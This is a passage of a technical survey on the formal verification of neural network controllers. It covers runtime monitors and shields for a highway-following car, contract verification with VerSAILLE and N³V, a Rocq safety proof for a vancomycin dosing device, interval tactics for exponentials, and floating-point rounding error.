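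An engineer could write this formula by hand, but Mitsch and Platzer point out two easy mistakes. One is to write the condition t⁺ = 0 because the program contains t := 0, although the clock has been running since that assignment. The other is to forget that x ≥ 0 has to hold at the start of the step as well as at the end. A derivation inside the prover rules out both mistakes. An earlier version of ModelPlex simplified its formulas with unverified outside programs, so the results needed a second proof.

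The controller monitor checks the first line of the formula before the command reaches the valve, and the wrapper sends the fallback if the check fails. The model monitor later checks the whole formula against the next snapshot and can detect a leak, a stuck valve or a controller that runs too late. This check has to allow some slack, since a real water level never equals x + f⁺·t⁺ exactly.

The model monitor detects a deviation only after it has happened. Suppose the tank has room for 1 litre, the next decision is up to 1 second away, and the controller chooses an inflow of 1 litre per second. The controller monitor accepts this, because the level will reach m at most. But if the pipe delivers 1.1 litres per second, the tank can overflow before the next snapshot. To prevent this, Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor, which allows for deviations from the model up to an assumed limit.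 If the flow can be off by 0.1 litres per second, the prediction monitor accepts an inflow of at most 0.9 litres per second.

### The highway car

Prebet and colleagues applied this method to a car that follows another car on a single lane. The neural car has position xe and speed ve, and the car ahead has position xo and speed vo. Both have length L, and they collide if their positions are less than L apart. The neural car can always brake with at least Bmin, and the car ahead never brakes harder than Bmax. If both start braking now, the neural car can stop in time if

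```
xe + ve²/(2Bmin) + L  ≤  xo + vo²/(2Bmax)
```

Each side of the condition contains a stopping point like the one in the braking identity. Suppose both cars travel at 30 metres per second, Bmin is 5 metres per second squared, Bmax is 10 metres per second squared and L is 5 metres. The neural car needs 900/10 = 90 metres to stop, and the car ahead needs 900/20 = 45 metres. The gap xo − xe must be at least 90 + 5 − 45 = 50 metres. Prebet and colleagues use ≤ in the slides of their talk, but their paper uses <, which rules out a gap of exactly 50 metres.

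This condition is enough if the neural car brakes at once. If it does something else, up to T seconds can pass before the controller runs again. With acceleration a, the car covers d = ve·T + a·T²/2 in that time, and its speed becomes ve + a·T. The distance it needs in total, including the braking afterwards, is

```
d + (ve + a·T)²/(2Bmin)  =  ve²/(2Bmin) + (1 + a/Bmin)·d
```

A normaliser can confirm this equation. The reaction time therefore adds the single term (1 + a/Bmin)·d to the left side of the condition. With a reaction time of 1 second, the example gives these gaps:

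| Proposed action | Acceleration (m/s²) | Added distance (m) | Gap needed (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −5 | 0 | 50 |
| Keep speed | 0 | 30 | 80 |
| Accelerate | 5 | 65 | 115 |

At a gap of 90 metres, the monitor lets the network hold the current speed, but the wrapper brakes if the network proposes to accelerate. With a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, the last two gaps would be only 53 and about 56 metres.

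An action that passes the test leaves enough room to brake at the next decision. The fallback therefore always remains available, which is the induction step of the safety proof. Two cases need separate formulas. If the network brakes harder than Bmin, the monitor still uses only Bmin, because the brakes may be weaker a moment later. If the car brakes more gently than Bmin but will stop within T seconds anyway, the monitor uses the point where the car will stop at that rate.

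The proof allows the car ahead to change its acceleration at any time within its limits. The worst case is that it brakes as hard as it can, since anything else leaves more room. If the neural car is in front, the danger comes from behind and the fallback is to accelerate. Prebet and colleagues reuse the argument for this case by describing both cars from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit. To that observer, a car that reaches the speed limit appears to stop. KeYmaera X checked the main proof for the car behind in about 15 seconds, over half of which was spent on quantifier elimination.

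The network in the case study scores three actions (brake, keep speed and accelerate) instead of outputting an acceleration, and ordinary code picks the action with the highest score. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second model that includes this choice and proved that it allows only what the first model allows. The resulting monitor always accepts braking, and it accepts either of the other two actions if the gap is large enough for that action. The simplified formula relies on the code around the network to turn scores into accelerations correctly.

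### Monitoring and shielding in simulation

The monitor replaces every rejected action with braking, even if the network's second-ranked action would have been safe. With shielding, the wrapper tests all three actions, removes those that fail, and picks the highest-scoring action that remains. At a gap of 90 metres, if the network scores accelerating highest, the vehicle can then keep its speed instead of braking.

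Prebet and colleagues tested both methods on a network with two layers of 256 units, in a highway simulator called highway-env. All runs started from states that satisfy the invariant. In the "default" runs, the simulator's own driver model controlled the car ahead. In the "braking" runs, the car ahead made an emergency stop, and the neural car could brake only with Bmin. The reward is the simulator's score for a drive, and each result covers 1,000 runs:

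| | Network alone | With monitor | With shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default: reward | 17.63 | 16.72 | 17.63 |
| Default: crashes | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Braking: reward | 5.44 | 16.47 | 16.47 |
| Braking: crashes | 99.6% | 0% | 0% |

The network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard, although it would have seemed safe if tested only in the default setting. Both methods prevented all of those crashes. Prebet and colleagues wrote the monitor for this test in Python, without the verified compilation that a tool called VeriPhy provides.

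### The monitor as the network's contract

The monitor's formula is also useful before deployment. A network verifier can search for a state in which the invariant holds but the network's output fails the monitor. If there is no such state, the monitor would never intervene, and the wrapper doesn't need it. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, call this method VerSAILLE and prove that it is sound:

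```
If no state x satisfies  invariant(x) and not monitor(x, network(x)),
then the system with this network is safe for unlimited time.
```

The system starts in a state that satisfies the invariant. The network's action in that state passes the monitor, so the verified model allows it. Every action the model allows preserves the invariant, so by induction the system always satisfies it.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate this with a toy car that must stay at a position p > 0 and whose controller sets the velocity v directly, at least every T seconds. The invariant is p > 0 and the monitor is p + T·v > 0. With T = 1, a controller that always chooses v = −p/2 passes, because p − p/2 is positive whenever p is. One that always chooses v = −1 fails at p = 0.5, and a verifier would find that counterexample or a similar one.

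The statement "if the invariant holds, the output passes the monitor" is a contract in the sense of the earlier sections. For the car in the cross-wind, people had to choose the contract and then check that the safety proof worked with it. VerSAILLE derives the contract from the safety proof, but people still have to write the controller's test into the model and find the invariant.

These contracts usually contain products and squares, such as ve², which verifiers like Marabou can't handle. Teuber and colleagues wrote N³V to solve this problem. The tool first replaces each curve with straight pieces. In their cruise-control example, a car closing in at relative speed v needs a distance p of at least v²/200. For speeds from 0 to 100, a rough replacement requires p ≥ 12.5 up to a speed of 50 and p ≥ 50 above it. At a speed of 60, the true limit is 18, so the replacement wrongly excludes distances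 between 18 and 50.

An existing verifier then searches for violations of the straight-line version. When it finds one, it also returns the region around it in which the network is a single linear function. An exact solver checks whether that region contains a violation of the original contract. This check is fairly easy because the solver handles one linear function instead of the whole network. The combined method is complete for networks of ReLU units, meaning that, given enough time, it either finds a violation or proves that none exists.

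The contracts also combine many conditions with "and" and "or". For one of the aircraft networks below, listing every combination could have produced 39 trillion cases. N³V grouped these cases into about 19,000 queries.

Teuber and colleagues tried VerSAILLE on three systems. For cruise control, they trained networks with two and four layers of 64 units, and each analysis with N³V took between 47 and 300 seconds. The larger network chose unsafe actions on about 3 per cent of its inputs, some of which led to crashes. They retrained it twice, starting about 13 per cent of the training runs in the regions where N³V had found unsafe actions. The retrained network was safe except at distances below 0.08, where an emergency-braking fallback can take over, so the wrapper needs a monitor only for those distances.

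They also gave a small part of this problem, 0.009 per cent of the states, to four reachability tools. Only one produced a proof, which established safety for 0.1 seconds and took 711 seconds to compute. N³V analysed the retrained network over the full range in 124 seconds, but it could use an existing proof about the car's motion, while the reachability tools had to analyse the motion and the network together.

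For aircraft collision avoidance, the model and the invariant came from an earlier proof by Jeannin and colleagues. The networks, again one for each piece of previous advice, have six layers of 45 units. Teuber and colleagues analysed eight of them for an approaching aircraft in level flight, leaving out the advice "clear of conflict". The networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" were safe, and each proof took about 20 minutes. The other six were unsafe, with between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of violations. In one case, the network reverses earlier advice to climb, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later. When the other aircraft climbs or descends, even the two safe networks can give dangerous advice.

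The last system was a Zeppelin that has to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. Its network controlled the Zeppelin for 30,000 simulated time steps without a crash, and Teuber and colleagues expected it to be safe or almost safe. But N³V found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space. The simulated gusts were random, so the sequences that cause a crash were very unlikely to occur.

The highway network also failed verification. In 3.6 hours, the tool listed 14,917 regions where the network violates the monitor. Prebet and colleagues simulated drives from these regions and found 538 crashes in the default setting, all of which the car could have avoided by braking. They then trained a smaller network, with two layers of 16 units, and had the car ahead make frequent emergency stops during training. This network had no crashes in 1,000 braking runs, but verification still found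 11,059 regions with violations. Simulations from those regions produced 4,852 crashes in the default setting and 8,713 in the braking setting. The number of units also matters, as the largest network that Teuber and colleagues had verified by 2024 had 270, far fewer than many networks in use.

### A simulator that differs from the model

Prebet and colleagues traced many of these failures to differences between the simulator and the written specification they had based their model on. The networks supplied with the case study controlled braking and acceleration only indirectly. Their "brake" action lowered a target speed by 5, and a simpler controller then adjusted the car's speed towards the target. If the car was travelling at 10 with a target of 20, "braking" set the target to 15 and the car sped up. Proofs about braking don't apply to such a car, so Prebet and colleagues changed the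 simulator's settings and trained new networks.

The simulator also made driving too easy for the network. The driver model for the other cars comes from research on traffic jams and rarely brakes hard, so the runs included few emergency stops. The brakes on the network's own car always worked at full strength, although the specification guarantees only Bmin. The runs also seem to start from a small part of the allowed states.

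With the smaller network, 181 crashes in the default setting and 40 in the braking setting still happened when the neural car braked as hard as it could from the start, even though the proof rules this out. The simulator's arithmetic caused these crashes by moving the cars in short jumps instead of continuously. With 100 steps per second instead of 10, they disappeared, while almost all the crashes caused by the network itself remained.

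Prebet and colleagues conclude that the current simulator is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They acknowledge that when the simulator and a model disagree, the error isn't always in the simulator. In this case they could check against a written specification, which many projects lack.

### How often a monitor intervenes

A monitor that uses worst-case assumptions at every step may reject so many actions that the fallback controls the vehicle most of the time. The learned controller would then be pointless, since a simple braking rule would do as well.

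The highway results suggest that the safeguards reduce performance only slightly. In the default setting, the monitor lowered the reward by about 5 per cent, and the shield didn't lower it at all. In the braking setting, both tripled the reward. The vehicle kept its speed in 6.3 per cent of time steps with the shield and in none with the monitor, which fits the explanation that the shield often has a milder option than braking. The reward is only an indirect measure of performance, though, because it depends on what the simulator's designers chose to score.

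How much the monitor restricts the network also depends on the numbers in the model. In the example, 45 of the 50 metres come from the difference between the neural car's guaranteed braking and the harder braking the other car might be capable of. If the guaranteed braking were 8 metres per second squared instead of 5, the neural car would need a gap of only about 16 metres. Better brakes and a shorter reaction time give the network more freedom without weakening the proof.

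Training can also reduce the interventions. The retrained cruise-control network, for example, would trigger its monitor only at very short distances. A shield can also operate during training, so that the network learns with only safe actions available. Shielding is harder when the output is a continuous number, such as a steering angle, because the shield has no short list of alternatives to choose from.

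None of these results comes from real traffic. The highway model has one lane, so no other car can cut into an 80-metre gap. A model that allowed cut-ins would probably need larger gaps, and its monitor would intervene more often.

### When the road differs from the model

The proof that the fallback is safe relies on the same physical model as the rest of the argument. If the road is icy and the brakes deliver 2 metres per second squared instead of the guaranteed 5, a car travelling at 30 metres per second needs 225 metres to stop instead of 90. A car that follows the monitor's 50-metre rule would brake as planned and still crash if the car ahead made an emergency stop. Sensor errors can cause a similar problem, because the model gives the controller exact speeds. If the sensor shows 30 metres per second and the true speed is 31, the stopping distance is about 6 metres longer than the monitor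 calculates.

Mitsch and Platzer accept this limit. Their guarantee for the fallback assumes a known bound on the deviation from the model, and they argue that no guarantee is possible without one. The designer can choose a bound that includes rarer, bad conditions, but the monitor then becomes more restrictive. With guaranteed braking of 2, for example, the rule would require 185 metres instead of 50, and the monitor would intervene far more often.

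If the deviation has no known bound, the model monitor still detects it at the next snapshot. The fallback is then the best available attempt, but it is no longer proven safe. Frequent alarms from the model monitor show that the model needs revision.

The shield on the highway car had this problem in practice. Its original design checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts, but the simulator differed from the model so often that the shield would have been off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore relaxed the rule to require only that the current state satisfy the invariant. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds below 0 or above the limit. These changes kept the shield on, but it also operated in situations the proof doesn't cover, where the absence of crashes was observed only in simulation.

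## Exponentials, logarithms and differential equations

The highway monitor only has to evaluate sums, products and quotients. A device that doses a drug acts on a concentration that rises and decays exponentially, and the tactics described so far can prove very little about such a curve. A ring normaliser does prove

```
exp(x) + exp(x) = 2·exp(x)
```

but only because its reifier has no rule for exp and records exp(x) as an unknown u, and u + u = 2u holds for every number. It can't prove exp(x + y) = exp(x)·exp(y), where it finds three unrelated unknowns.

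Linear arithmetic tactics fail on exp(x) ≥ 1 + x because they treat exp(x) as an arbitrary variable u. The goal becomes u ≥ 1 + x, which is false for u = 0 and x = 0, and no hypothesis rules those values out. Quantifier elimination accepts only polynomials, and nobody knows whether any algorithm could decide every statement that also contains exp.

A proof that involves exp needs either library theorems about the function or numerical bounds on its values. Daggitt and colleagues used both in their Rocq proof that an antibiotic device is safe.

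### A device that doses vancomycin

The device gives a patient the antibiotic vancomycin at regular intervals. Its network receives the current concentration in the blood and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and it outputs a dose D. The model is the one-compartment model of pharmacology, which treats the body as a single volume of blood, Vd. The drug enters the blood at a rate ka and leaves it at a rate ke. If A is the amount not yet absorbed and C is the concentration, then

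```
A′ = −ka·A
C′ = ka·A/Vd − ke·C
```

After a single dose at time 0, the solution is

```
C(D, t) = D·ka/(Vd·(ka − ke)) · (exp(−ke·t) − exp(−ka·t))
```

The Rocq proof starts from this formula, so the differential equations don't appear in it. Differentiating the formula shows that it satisfies them. Deriving the formula in Rocq would also require a proof that no other solution exists. The general theorem for this, the Picard-Lindelöf theorem, is the main result that Daggitt and colleagues found missing from the library.

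For the car, four numbers described the whole state. Here the current concentration isn't enough to predict the next one, because part of the last dose may still be waiting to be absorbed. The total is therefore a sum over all past doses, where T is the time between doses:

```
total(t) = sum over i of  max(0, C(Di, t − i·T))
```

Before dose i, the formula for C gives a negative number, and the maximum replaces it with 0. Daggitt and colleagues call this sum an overestimate, although the contributions of separate doses should add up exactly because the equations are linear. For an upper limit, the sum only needs to be high enough.

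The claim is that the total never exceeds a safe limit, however many doses the device gives. The contract, as before, keeps the current concentration plus the peak of the new dose within the limit. The proof is by induction on the number of doses. Suppose the claim holds for the doses so far, and the device gives one more:

1. Up to the moment of the new dose, its contribution is 0, so the total is the same as before.
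2. After that moment, every older dose is past its peak. Together the older doses contribute at most what they contributed when the new dose was given.
3. The new dose contributes at most its peak, so by the contract the total stays within the limit.

Step 2 requires that doses are never closer together than the time to the peak. The generated Rocq file sets ka to 4.5, ke to 3.5, Vd to 10, the limit to 30 and T to 2. With these values, the concentration from a dose of 700 peaks at about 29 after 0.25 units of time. If the device could act again after 0.05 units, it would measure a concentration of about 12.9, and the contract would allow another dose of 400. The total concentration would then reach about 45.

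### An irrational peak

The concentration peaks when its rate of change is 0, which means ka·exp(−ka·t) = ke·exp(−ke·t). Solving for t gives

```
t* = ln(ka/ke)/(ka − ke)
```

With the rates in the file, t* is ln(9/7), about 0.2513. (Swapping the two rates, as in the printed command, gives the same time.) This number is irrational, and Marabou accepts only linear constraints with rational constants. The specification therefore contains four extra constants, which are rational bounds on the two exponentials at the peak:

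```
0.3227 ≤ exp(−4.5·t*) ≤ 0.3228
0.4149 ≤ exp(−3.5·t*) ≤ 0.4150
```

The factor D·ka/(Vd·(ka − ke)) is 0.45·D. To get an upper bound on the peak, Vehicle takes the larger bound for the exponential that counts positively and the smaller bound for the one it subtracts:

```
C + 0.45·D·(0.4150 − 0.3227)  ≤  30
```

This is the contract given earlier as roughly C + 0.0415·D ≤ 30, and Marabou can check the network against it because it is linear in C and D. The bracket is slightly larger than the true difference, so the contract is slightly too strict. For a patient with none of the drug in the blood, the largest permitted dose falls from about 723 to 722. The rounding is safe only if D isn't negative, which the specification requires separately. If ka is smaller than ke, the factor in front of the bracket is negative, and the specification uses the opposite bounds.

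Marabou can't check the four constants. Daggitt and colleagues proved them in Rocq with the `interval` tactic. For these rates, a person could prove them by hand, because exp(−4.5·t*) is (7/9) to the power 4.5. Its square is (7/9)⁹, about 0.10416, which lies between 0.3227² and 0.3228². For rates of 4.51 and 3.47, the same method would need the 104th power instead of the square.

### Enclosures with outward rounding

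The `interval` tactic replaces each number with an enclosure, a pair of bounds with the true value between them. After every operation it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so rounding can widen an enclosure but can't exclude the true value. The first exponential works out as follows with five decimals:

| Expression | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5/3.5 | 1.28571 | 1.28572 |
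| ln(4.5/3.5) | 0.25131 | 0.25132 |
| −4.5·ln(4.5/3.5) | −1.13094 | −1.13089 |
| exp of that | 0.32272 | 0.32275 |

The last enclosure lies between 0.3227 and 0.3228, which proves the bounds. With three decimals, the calculation would end with an enclosure from 0.321 to 0.325, which is correct but too wide to prove them. A failed attempt therefore doesn't show that the goal is false. The tactic normally works with 53 binary digits, or about sixteen decimal digits.

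The rows for ln and exp need bounds on the functions themselves. Faissole, Geneau de Lamarlière and Melquiond (2024), in *End-To-End Formal Verification of a Fast and Accurate Floating-Point Approximation*, describe the tactic's original method for exp. It uses exp(x) = (exp(x/2))² to halve the argument until it lies between −1/256 and 0. For x = −1.1309, this takes nine halvings and leaves −u with u of about 0.0022. For such a small u, the sums

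```
1 − u,    1 − u + u²/2,    1 − u + u²/2 − u³/6
```

are alternately below and above exp(−u). Squaring the first two sums nine times gives an enclosure for exp(x) from 0.3223 to 0.3228. If the third sum replaces the first as the lower bound, the enclosure narrows to between 0.3227 and 0.3228.

Faissole and colleagues replaced this method with one that is closer to ordinary numerical software and uses a table of 64 values and a polynomial of degree 5. They proved the new code correct in Rocq before letting other proofs depend on it. It computes exp about 20 times faster than the old method.

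Like `ring`, the tactic uses reflection. By default it runs on the processor's floating-point numbers and Rocq's fast evaluator, so both become part of the trusted base. It can also emulate floating-point numbers inside the logic. Melquiond (2022) writes in *Formal Proofs and Numerical Computations* that this version needs no axioms beyond those for the real numbers.

### Subdivision and polynomials

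The four bounds contain no variables. With a variable, intervals can be far too wide, as they were for networks. Suppose we want to prove, for every t from 0 to 1, that

```
exp(−3.5·t) − exp(−4.5·t)  ≤  0.0923
```

The true maximum is about 0.0922. Over the whole range, the first exponential lies between 0.030 and 1 and the second between 0.011 and 1, so the computed upper bound for the difference is 0.989.

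Subdividing the range helps because both exponentials are nearly constant on a short piece. But the margin is so small that the pieces near the peak would have to be shorter than about 0.00006.

Polynomials work better. As Melquiond describes the method, the tactic computes a polynomial p and a small interval that contains the difference between the expression and p for every value in the range. It then checks that p plus this interval stays within the required bounds. If not, it splits the range and starts again. Near the peak, both exponentials fall at the same rate, about 1.45. These slopes cancel when the tactic subtracts the polynomials, so it still gets a good bound on a much longer piece of the range.

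Using higher-degree polynomials in the enclosures can make the tactic much faster. In their proof about the new code for exp, Faissole and colleagues needed a very tight bound on the error of a polynomial. The tactic proved the bound in a tenth of a second with polynomials of degree 10 in the enclosures, in about a second with degree 3, and in about a minute with degree 2. With degree 1, it didn't seem to finish.

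### Inequalities that become equalities

The tactic can't be expected to prove exp(x) ≥ 1 + x for x between −1 and 1, because both sides equal 1 at x = 0. On the piece from −0.01 to 0.01, the polynomial for exp(x) − 1 − x is roughly x²/2, with an error of up to ±0.0000002, so the computed lower bound is just below 0. On a shorter piece the bound is closer to 0 but usually still negative, so the tactic keeps splitting until it reaches its limit. *CoqInterval*, Melquiond's manual for the tactic, gives the default limit as 15 levels of splitting, or up to 32,768 pieces. The weaker claim exp(x) ≥ 0.999 + x avoids this problem because its two sides differ by 0.001 at x = 0.

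The original inequality is easy to prove with calculus. The derivative of exp(x) − 1 − x is exp(x) − 1, which is negative for x < 0 and positive for x > 0, so the function has its minimum at x = 0, where it equals 0.

The dosing proof needs an inequality of the same kind, that a dose never contributes more than its peak, and the two sides are equal at t*. The `interval` tactic also requires a numerical range for every variable, but the rates ka and ke are symbols in the general proof. Daggitt and colleagues therefore proved the inequality with derivatives and used `interval` only for the constants.

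### Bounds from the differential equation

Many differential equations have no solution that one can write down as a formula. It is still possible to prove bounds by comparing rates of change. Take y′ = y with y = 1 at time 0, whose solution is exp(t), and the candidate upper bound

```
q = 1 + t + t²
```

Here q′ − q = (1 + 2t) − (1 + t + t²) = t − t², which is nonnegative for t between 0 and 1 by the earlier certificate for x − x². The difference y − q starts at 0, and its rate of change on this interval is at most y − q, so it can increase only where it is already positive. It therefore never becomes positive, so exp(t) ≤ 1 + t + t² for t between 0 and 1, and exp(1) ≤ 3.

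This argument leaves only a polynomial inequality to check, so the methods for polynomials apply again. *Axiomatization of Compact Initial Value Problems* (2024) shows that differential dynamic logic can prove upper bounds on exponentials this way to any accuracy, using polynomials of higher degree. The time range has to be bounded, because exponential growth eventually overtakes every polynomial. For a device that acts at regular intervals, a proof can still cover unlimited time if each interval needs only a bounded range and induction covers the sequence of intervals.

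### How much of the proof was automatic

Daggitt and colleagues report that their Rocq script has about 1,200 lines. It makes roughly 860 uses of `apply`, `rewrite` and `exact`, basic tactics for which the user typically names the next fact to use. It calls two automatic tactics, linear arithmetic 25 times and `interval` 10 times, which together make up only about one step in 25.

A single call can do more than the count suggests. Hölzl (2009), in *Proving Inequalities over Reals with Computation in Isabelle/HOL*, takes an example from the verification of a flight control system, a formula stating that an aircraft flying at 128.6 metres per second with a bank angle of 35 degrees turns at between 3 and 3.1 degrees per second. A proof by hand takes about a page, but his automatic method handles formulas of this kind.

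Even so, the tactics in the dosing proof only settled calculations that people had already set up. People had to find the formula for the peak, notice that the contribution from older doses must be falling, restrict the dosing interval accordingly and choose the induction. The car's proof also needed a person to find the invariant, but the rest was mostly arithmetic. A second device with exponential decay would probably take less work, since its proof could reuse much of the structure. Daggitt and colleagues expect the method to carry over, though they have tried it on only one device.

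### Libraries as a precondition

The script uses about 200 items from existing libraries. About 25 are lemmas on derivatives, 20 on limits and continuity, and 20 on exponentials and logarithms. The one lemma missing from the library was a rule for differentiating a maximum. The sum over doses contains a maximum, which has a corner at the moment of each dose. Daggitt and colleagues proved that the derivative of the maximum of two continuous functions is the derivative of the larger one wherever the functions differ, and the library now includes this result. They also had to connect two versions of the real numbers, because the calculus lemmas use one and `interval` uses the other.

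Most of what such a proof needs also exists in Isabelle/HOL, including Hölzl's method for bounds. *Verified Real Number Calculations* (Daumas, Lester and Muñoz, 2007) had already combined proved bounds on elementary functions with interval splitting and Taylor series in PVS, another proof assistant. Lean has newer tools, including LeanCert's *Point Inequality Tactic (interval_decide)*, which proves goals such as exp(1) ≤ 3, and *FloatLib* (2026), which provides proved rational enclosures of exp and log.

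Imandra has real numbers but no exponentials, logarithms, limits or derivatives in its standard libraries. Daggitt and colleagues suggest defining exp there as a sequence of rational approximations with a known rate of convergence, so that every theorem about it could also be run as a computation.

The Agda translation, which has only rational numbers, can't express the dosing formula directly because exp(−3.5) is irrational. The same restriction already ruled out networks with tanh. Daggitt and colleagues used Rocq for the dosing proof instead of building the missing Agda libraries.

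### Limits of the dosing model

The network learned from simulated data, which leaves open whether its doses would treat an infection. This doesn't weaken the safety theorem, which depends only on the contract that a dose must be positive and not too large. A network that always gave a tiny dose would also satisfy that contract.

The one-compartment model leaves out the movement of the drug between blood and tissue. Models with more compartments add exponential terms, and the peak then generally has no simple formula, so the proof would need another way to bound it.

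The Rocq proof holds for any two different positive rates, but Marabou checked the network for only one pair. Patients with weak kidneys eliminate vancomycin more slowly. If ke were 1 instead of 3.5, the dose of 700 would peak at about 46, far above the limit, instead of 29. Each set of rates therefore needs its own check of the network, and somebody has to measure the rates. With the rates in the file, less than 1 per cent of a dose's peak concentration remains when the next dose is due, so this example hardly tests the build-up from repeated doses.

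The printed definitions also leave any concentration present before the first dose out of the sum over doses, although it affects the size of that dose. The theorem as printed therefore bounds only the drug that the device has given.

The contract covers temperatures from 36.5 to 40 degrees, white blood cell counts from 7.5 to 20, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100. The theorem guarantees nothing for a patient with a temperature of 40.5, so the wrapper would have to detect such inputs and withhold the dose.

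## Machine arithmetic in place of real numbers

The proofs about the car, the highway monitor and the dosing device all use exact numbers. The processor in such a device usually works with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits and an exponent. Double precision keeps 53 digits, single precision 24 and half precision 11. If a result needs more digits, the processor rounds it, normally to the nearest number it can store. In double precision this gives

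```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3  =  0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)  =  0.6
```

Floating-point addition is commutative but not associative, so floating-point numbers don't form a ring. An equation that the `ring` tactic proves for the real numbers can therefore be false for the floating-point numbers the wrapper computes with.

Floating-point arithmetic can also make an increasing function decrease in places. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use because it takes little computation. Over the real numbers, SoftSign always increases with x. In single precision, x = 15 gives 0.9375, but x = 15.0000029 gives 0.9374999.

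Floating-point formats also include NaN ("not a number"), which results from operations such as dividing 0 by 0. The processor treats every "less than" or "at least" comparison with NaN as false. For real numbers, "reject the action if the gap is less than 50" and "accept the action if the gap is at least 50" are the same rule. But if a faulty sensor makes the gap NaN, a monitor with the first rule accepts the action and a monitor with the second rejects it.

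### Finitely many cases

Questions about floating-point inputs are decidable in principle, because a computer could try every input. A function of one single-precision number has about 4.3 billion possible inputs, few enough to test them all. Manino and colleagues found the right answers for many of their test problems this way.

The car's contract has two inputs. About 2.16 billion single-precision numbers lie between −3.25 and 3.25, so there are about 4.7 billion billion pairs, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 150 years. But if the sensor delivers 12-bit readings, there are fewer than 17 million pairs, and testing them all at a thousand per second takes under five hours. If the device always rounds in the same way, passing this test proves the contract for the real device, including its compiler and processor. Most networks have too many inputs to test this way,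 so the proof needs another method.

### Bounding the rounding error

One remedy is to bound the total rounding error and add it to the safety margin. Proof tools represent rounding as a function on the real numbers. If fl(x) is the stored number nearest to x, the processor's sum of a and b is fl(a + b). This expression is still over the real numbers, so the earlier tactics can work with it. Flocq, a Rocq library by Boldo and Melquiond, defines such functions and proves facts about them.

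*Certifying floating-point implementations using Gappa* (2008) describes Gappa, a tool that computes bounds for expressions that contain rounding. The car's input scaling, (x + 4)/8, is a simple example. For a reading x between −3.25 and 3.25, the exact sum x + 4 lies between 0.75 and 7.25. Single-precision numbers between 4 and 8 are 2⁻²¹ apart, so rounding moves the sum by at most half of that, 2⁻²². Dividing by 8 is exact because it changes only the exponent.

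Gappa also generates a proof of each bound. *Wave Equation Numerical Resolution* (2011), a proof about a numerical C program, uses a Rocq tactic that sends the current goal to Gappa. The tactic turns the returned certificate into a complete Rocq proof, so the result doesn't depend on trusting Gappa.

Long sums need more care because rounding errors can accumulate. Each single-precision operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, about 0.00000006, unless the result is extremely large or small. For a sum of n products, the total error is at most roughly n times 2⁻²⁴ times the sum of the products' absolute values. If a unit has 1,000 inputs and the products' absolute values add up to 100, the bound is about 0.006.

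### How much rounding the car tolerates

Rounding doesn't affect the identity for the car's motion, because the device never computes it. The identity describes positions, velocities and wind on a real road as real numbers, and addition of real numbers is associative. Since the safety theorem covers every controller that satisfies the contract, the engineer only has to redo the contract proof for the rounded function in the device.

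The contract of Daggitt and colleagues leaves no margin for rounding error, because the car's safety proof already uses the full 3 metres to the edge of the road. A network with |r| = 1.249999999 at some pair of readings satisfies the contract, but a rounding error of 0.00000001 there can break it. At worst, the car would then cross the edge by about a hundred-millionth of a metre. That is harmless, but the theorem would no longer apply, and the contract does not ensure that the rounding error stays that small.

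Because the bound is strict, each particular network does leave some room. Its largest |r| over the permitted readings is below 1.25, and it can tolerate any rounding error smaller than the difference. The contract doesn't state how large this difference is, so the designer has to reserve an amount, for example by verifying the exact network against 1.24:

```
if |controller(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.24
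and |device(x0, x1) − controller(x0, x1)| ≤ 0.01,
then |device(x0, x1) + 2·x0 − x1| < 1.25
```

A linear arithmetic tactic proves this implication. The total rounding error in one call of the controller must now stay within 0.01. Each step of the safety proof starts from the same invariant, so errors from earlier calls don't count toward this limit.

Input scaling uses very little of the error budget. The rounded scaled value is the exact scaled value of a slightly different reading, at most 2⁻²² metres away. That reading is still in the permitted range, because single precision can store 0.75 and 7.25 exactly and rounding never moves a sum past them. The exact contract therefore holds for that reading, and replacing the slightly different readings with the true ones changes 2·x0 − x1 by at most 3·2⁻²², about 0.0000007. In half precision the same calculation gives 0.006, more than half the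 budget. The error from rounding the raw reading when it is stored counts towards the sensor's error allowance of 0.25.

The total can be small. For the function −16·u0 + 8·u1 + 4, the multiplications are exact because 8 and 16 are powers of 2, and the two additions contribute at most 0.000001. With the scaling, the total is less than 0.000002. Since r is 0 in exact arithmetic, the function could tolerate an error of almost 1.25. For the 20,000-node network, the total depends on the weights, and Marabou's result doesn't include a bound on it.

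Teuber and colleagues' VerSAILLE method also treats the network's arithmetic as exact. *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (2025) fixes this by including the arithmetic error in the safety proof. It models the system as a game in which one player steers and the other disturbs the system within a fixed limit. If the first player can always keep the system safe, an automatic tuner can choose a fixed-point format for each operation so that the total error stays below the limit. The safety guarantee has no time limit. The case studies come from cars and aircraft.

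### Reasoning bit by bit

A bit-precise verifier works on the program's actual stored values, so its result needs no separate error bound. Manino and colleagues tested eight such tools on 912 C programs, ranging from single activation functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11 per cent of the programs, a wrong one on 3 per cent, and none on the rest. About one in five verdicts was wrong. The tools couldn't reliably check more than one layer of a network at a time.

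That error rate is a reason to want a second check even for wrappers, which are much smaller than networks and look like a better target for verification. Wrappers that call functions such as exp or tanh can also compute different values on two devices from the same source code, because the C standard leaves the exact results of these functions to each implementation. Manino and colleagues gave the tools explicit code for such functions, but the tools' results changed little.

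### From a safety proof to machine code

Interval arithmetic needs no separate error analysis, because each interval contains the exact value. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) uses intervals to turn a monitor defined over real numbers into machine code, with a proof at each stage.

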